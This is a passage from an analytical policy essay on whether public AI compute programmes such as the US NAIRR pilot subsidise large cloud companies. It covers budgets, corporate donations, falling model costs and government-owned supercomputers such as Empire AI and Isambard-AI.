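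Tan and colleagues conceded to the critics that if governments pay for inference, Meta and other companies that release models stand to benefit, because cheaper inference makes products built on those models more profitable. A public service that ran only Meta's models would subsidize Meta even if the government owned every chip. Offering models from many developers, including public ones, could reduce the problem.

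Their answer to the worry that public AI would be inefficient and open to capture is less convincing. They cited GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as successful public projects, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an institution that resists capture. These examples show that governments can build advanced technology, but they do not rule out private companies collecting most of the gains, and the internet gives some reason to worry that they will.

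### Does cheaper AI weaken the argument?

The 2023 texts assumed that useful AI would stay expensive. Epoch AI has since estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are only some months behind the best models.

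Vipra and West thought any competitor in the market for large models would have to build something bigger than the current leader. They also doubted that small developers could catch up by training on a stronger model's answers, since early experiments had copied ChatGPT's style better than its abilities. By whatever mix of methods, the Chinese companies have come closer to the leaders than Vipra and West expected, and a university can now download a model that would have led the field not long ago.

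This weakens the argument about serving models most. A public laboratory with a modest number of chips can now offer researchers capabilities that only a few companies could supply in 2023, so the second step of the 2021 letter's argument looks much weaker.

The argument about the most advanced models is stronger, because the Epoch figure measures the falling cost of a fixed level of performance, while the leading companies keep improving performance. Researchers who want to train a frontier model still need many chips from a small number of suppliers. Lower prices can also increase total spending. If the cost of an answer falls 13-fold and people request 20 times as many answers, the cloud companies' revenue from them rises by about half.

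Open-weight models do not remove the dependence on large companies either. Many customers will run them on rented chips, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is itself a large cloud company. Developers can also stop offering open or free access. Tan and colleagues cited reports that Meta was moving towards closed models, and noted that Alibaba withdrew free access to its Qwen Code service in April 2026. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them but could not count on getting the next version.

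Cheaper AI changes what a public programme should buy. A few thousand chips that run and adapt existing open models would now help university research a lot. Training new frontier models would take far more money, and the government would have to buy from the same few suppliers that worried the critics.

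## Does the charge fit the plans and machines that followed?

The 2021 letter predicted that the government would have to pay the cloud companies because it had nowhere else to get enough compute. Since then, the Task Force has published a budget, NSF has run its pilot, and several governments have built their own AI supercomputers.

### What the $2.25 billion was for

In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, a 2024 chapter, the AI Now Institute wrote that the final NAIRR plan amounted to subsidies for an already concentrated cloud market. The institute read the budget as $2.25 billion in six-year contracts for cloud services, capped at $200 million per provider, with at least six providers in each round.

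The numbers are right, but most of the money did not have to go to cloud companies. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set the $2.25 billion aside for "resource providers", which included universities and federally funded laboratories as well as companies. A provider could expand an existing university machine, build a new one or sell time on a commercial cloud. Some of the money was for data, software and training. The Task Force did not fix the balance between public and commercial machines, which would depend on which providers applied and won.

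Its cost estimate suggests that it mainly had purchased machines in mind. It based the estimate on what one federal agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, and it expected a typical six-year award to spend 45% on buying equipment and 55% on running it. The largest award would therefore buy $90 million of hardware and pay $110 million for staff, power and maintenance. Supercomputer centres budget this way, but a customer who rents from Amazon has no hardware to buy.

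The $200 million cap alone would have been weak protection. The Task Force planned to commit $750 million every two years, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have won $200 million each and taken 80% of a round. But the plan also called for at least 18 providers once all three rounds were running, and it let providers compete again only from the sixth year. If that means each provider could win only one award before then, the three companies could have collected at most $600 million in the first six years, or 27% of the total.

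The cloud companies might have received more money indirectly. The plan allowed agencies to give the operating organisation money to buy cloud services, and NSF already had a model for this in CloudBank, a portal through which researchers use cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. So the plan could have sent these companies a lot of money, but AI Now was wrong to treat the whole budget as theirs.

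### Can a small programme entrench a large company?

The $2.25 billion comes to $375 million a year across all providers. The 2024 chapter also used Amazon's $35 billion pledge for Virginia for comparison. That pledge ran to 2040, or about $2 billion a year, so the annual gap was smaller than the totals suggest. The gap has since become much larger. In early 2025 Amazon told investors it expected to invest about $100 billion that year, mostly in AI. At that rate it would spend the NAIRR's annual budget for providers in about a day and a half. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

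So the NAIRR would hardly have mattered as a source of sales. Even $600 million, split equally among three companies over six years, is about $33 million a year each. The 2024 chapter also cites an estimate that the federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI-related contracts in 2022, nearly nine times what the NAIRR would have paid all its providers in a year. Ordinary government purchasing is probably the bigger concern for anyone worried about public payments to large AI companies.

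A programme can still matter to a company because of the people it reaches. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to serve 150,000 researchers and students, which works out at $2,500 each per year. The revenue would be negligible to Amazon, but the company would benefit if a large part of a generation of AI researchers learned to work on its cloud and later chose it for their employers.

The plan offered some protection against this. Users would have been able to choose among providers, and a standard software environment would have run on all of them, so that a researcher could move from Azure to a university cluster without rebuilding everything. Companies also had reasons other than sales to take part, since they could contribute computing time in return for recruitment pipelines or the chance to learn from users' research. The board advising on technology would represent industry and government,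 "with some academic involvement".

A programme can therefore be too small to compete with the cloud companies and still be useful to them, but that usefulness does not amount to entrenchment. To show entrenchment, someone would need to follow researchers after their free computing time ran out, see which services they bought, and compare their choices with those of researchers who had never used the NAIRR.

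### Who supplied the pilot?

Congress did not fund the Task Force's plan, so the pilot ran on machines the agencies already paid for and on donations from companies. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated in 2024 that the first six public resources together had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s. The Summit supercomputer accounted for 87.5% of that and was due to retire in October 2024. The rest equalled roughly 625 H100s, which the pilot shared with other scientific users.

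CSET also added up the time that AI projects actually received. It was enough to train one model the size of GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, and the pilot had divided it among many projects. The estimate left out the companies' contributions, of which NSF lists these among others:

| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, plus access to models |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, of which $24 million was time on its DGX Cloud service |
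| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Google | Licences for its Colab programming notebooks, and help with datasets and competitions |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects; up to $250,000 in access for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |

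A smaller cloud company, Voltage Park, joined later with one million hours on Nvidia H100s, according to NSF. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year.

These companies were giving services away, so the pilot does not fit the simplest version of the subsidy charge. The broader version, in which public money extends a company's reach, fits a little better. Smith (2024) reported in *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* that in December 2024 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to support research groups using Nvidia's DGX Cloud. The university got the money, but its staff would help researchers adopt an Nvidia product.

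The critics had also complained in 2021 that people from technology companies helped design the programme. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), which announced the company's gift, supports this complaint. Its author recalled helping to propose an early version of the NAIRR while serving on the National Security Commission on AI.

No published count shows what share of the pilot's computing came from companies. The closest figures are from a talk by an NSF official, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). By the end of March 2025, agencies had supported 266 projects and companies 172, with some projects in both groups. A project that used a few thousand dollars of access to a language model counts the same as one that used hundreds of chips for a month. Antypas also reported that the largest computing awards involved industry and the Energy Department.

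She called the partnership "VERY advantageous" because it gave researchers a richer set of resources than a purely public programme could. This is true for some research, because a public laboratory cannot offer access to GPT or Claude unless OpenAI or Anthropic agrees.

### Strings attached to the gifts

AI Now objected that donors could decide who used their resources and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic did set such conditions, but OpenAI steered its larger gift towards safety and social effects, which are among the subjects that supporters of the NAIRR accused companies of neglecting. The relationship this creates is more troubling than the condition itself, because a researcher who tests OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits may hesitate to publish something that puts the next grant at risk.

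Companies also helped allocate resources. Outside reviewers judged each proposal, and then a committee with a representative from every provider matched the successful projects to machines. Applicants who wanted only public resources could ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies, according to Michael and Middelkoop (2025) in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. This is a sensible safeguard, but researchers studying a company's own model might be unable to use it because they need that company's resources.

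By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "On Pause". *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which Maytal Dahan of the Texas Advanced Computing Center presented in January 2026, showed all three still paused. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still offering cloud time.

If the pilot were a valuable way to win customers, it would be odd for two of the three largest cloud companies to be missing from it for months. The pauses suggest a different problem, that a donor can stop giving. A laboratory that has built its work around Amazon's tools must then pay Amazon's prices or start again elsewhere, so Amazon may gain a customer without having planned to.

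### Could governments build their own?

The public machines in the pilot improved after Summit's retirement. The January 2026 list has 1,360 H100s or closely related Nvidia chips, in five systems at university supercomputer centres. NSF is also paying for a much larger university-run facility, led by the Texas centre, which it has called a key element of a future NAIRR. Antypas put the facility's funding at about $457 million, more than the Task Force wanted to spend on all providers in a year, and expected it to start operating in fiscal 2027.

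Other governments had already shown that public machines could train large models. In March 2022, five months after the AI Now letter, an international group of researchers began training BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that French public research bodies own and run. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. AI Now had seen "no scenario" for separate infrastructure in the short or medium term. That claim was too strong, even though AI Now was writing about an American programme for thousands of users, which is harder to provide than a single training run.

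BLOOM was trained on a public supercomputer, but Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the project, used commercial clouds to make the model available to the public. Research supercomputers run jobs from a queue, which suits training but not a service that must answer thousands of people at once. A government that wants independence from the cloud companies therefore has to pay for systems to serve models as well as train them.

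Britain's Isambard-AI is a public research machine that the University of Bristol runs with government money. It opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, four times the number on the NAIRR's January list.

American states have had mixed results. New York's Empire AI, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in early 2024, is a university consortium with its own computing centre. The 2024 chapter reports $275 million from the state and $125 million from the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. The first machine began running at the University at Buffalo late in 2024. California's CalCompute, intended for the University of California, has moved much more slowly. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would also have started planning for CalCompute. A law he signed in 2025 set up a group to design it and report by January 2027, but deferred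 its funding.

All of these working machines use Nvidia chips. So does every machine with GPUs on the NAIRR's federal list, although the list also includes smaller experimental systems with chips from Cerebras, Intel, Groq and others. Governments have managed fairly easily without Amazon's data centres but have found Nvidia's hardware very hard to replace. This matters for the subsidy charge because when a government rents, the cloud company collects the whole payment and passes some of it to its suppliers. Under the Task Force's model for an owned machine, hardware makers would receive at most 45%, and much of the rest would pay for a public institution's staff and electricity.

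### The case for owning

The best argument for public ownership is financial and does not depend on any view about Big Tech. Ho and colleagues reported that renting computing time costs three to eight times as much as owning a university machine. At those ratios, $200 million of rented time provides as much computing as $25 million to $67 million spent on a university machine.

The ratios come from 2021 and in some ways overstate the advantage of owning machines. They are based on heavy use, and a university may not count the cost of its buildings. A large government buyer could also negotiate a discount on rentals. But the gap is wide enough that a national programme with a permanent queue should probably own most of its machines and rent only to cover sudden peaks or to get unusual chips.

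Summit gives some support to the case for commercial cloud. Stanford's Etchemendy had warned that a public supercomputer would soon be obsolete, and Summit, which supplied most of the pilot's public compute, was due to retire a little more than six years after its launch. To deal with obsolescence, the Task Force planned to replace about a third of the NAIRR's resources every two years. That plan works only if Congress keeps funding it, whereas a cloud company replaces its chips without waiting for an appropriation.

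Some advocates of public ownership agree with AI Now that the market is concentrated, but they see this as a reason for governments to build, while AI Now gave it in 2021 as a reason not to try. When New York announced Empire AI, it warned that computing resources were "increasingly concentrated in the hands of large technology companies" and that public interest organisations and small companies were being left behind. Open Future and Tan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about models.

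### What AI Now wants instead

AI Now had softened its position by 2024. In the letter, it had asked the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure. In the 2024 chapter, it called licensing from cloud companies "a pragmatic path to implementation in the short term" because there were few alternatives, though it still expected licensing to entrench those companies. It also recognised that Empire AI would own its infrastructure instead of licensing it.

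The chapter did not endorse Empire AI, however. It discussed the state programmes under the heading "Public Compute, Without Scale", and argued that neither buying cloud services nor subsidising chip factories would deal with monopoly in computing "absent other policy measures". This argument allows for public compute alongside regulation, such as the structural separation that Vipra and West had proposed. But AI Now did not say which measures would be enough for its support, and it still asked why AI deserved extra public money.

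Kak and West had published an article in *Foreign Policy* that February, *The Problem With Public-Private Partnerships in AI*. The chapter cites it for the argument that bringing more people into AI does little to challenge the companies if those companies still decide what AI research is for. Public ownership of the machines does not solve this problem, because a university could use a state supercomputer to build a slightly weaker version of a commercial chatbot.

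The pilot's awards give some idea of what researchers do with public machines. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes doctoral students at the University of Utah who used DeltaAI, a public system in Illinois, to test whether compressed language models are reliable. Such models are cheaper to run, so the work could help organisations that cannot afford the largest ones. NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets scientists examine and alter the internal workings of very large models. Both projects pursue their own aims rather than imitating commercial products. Another award went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and would have had less trouble than most researchers getting computing time elsewhere.
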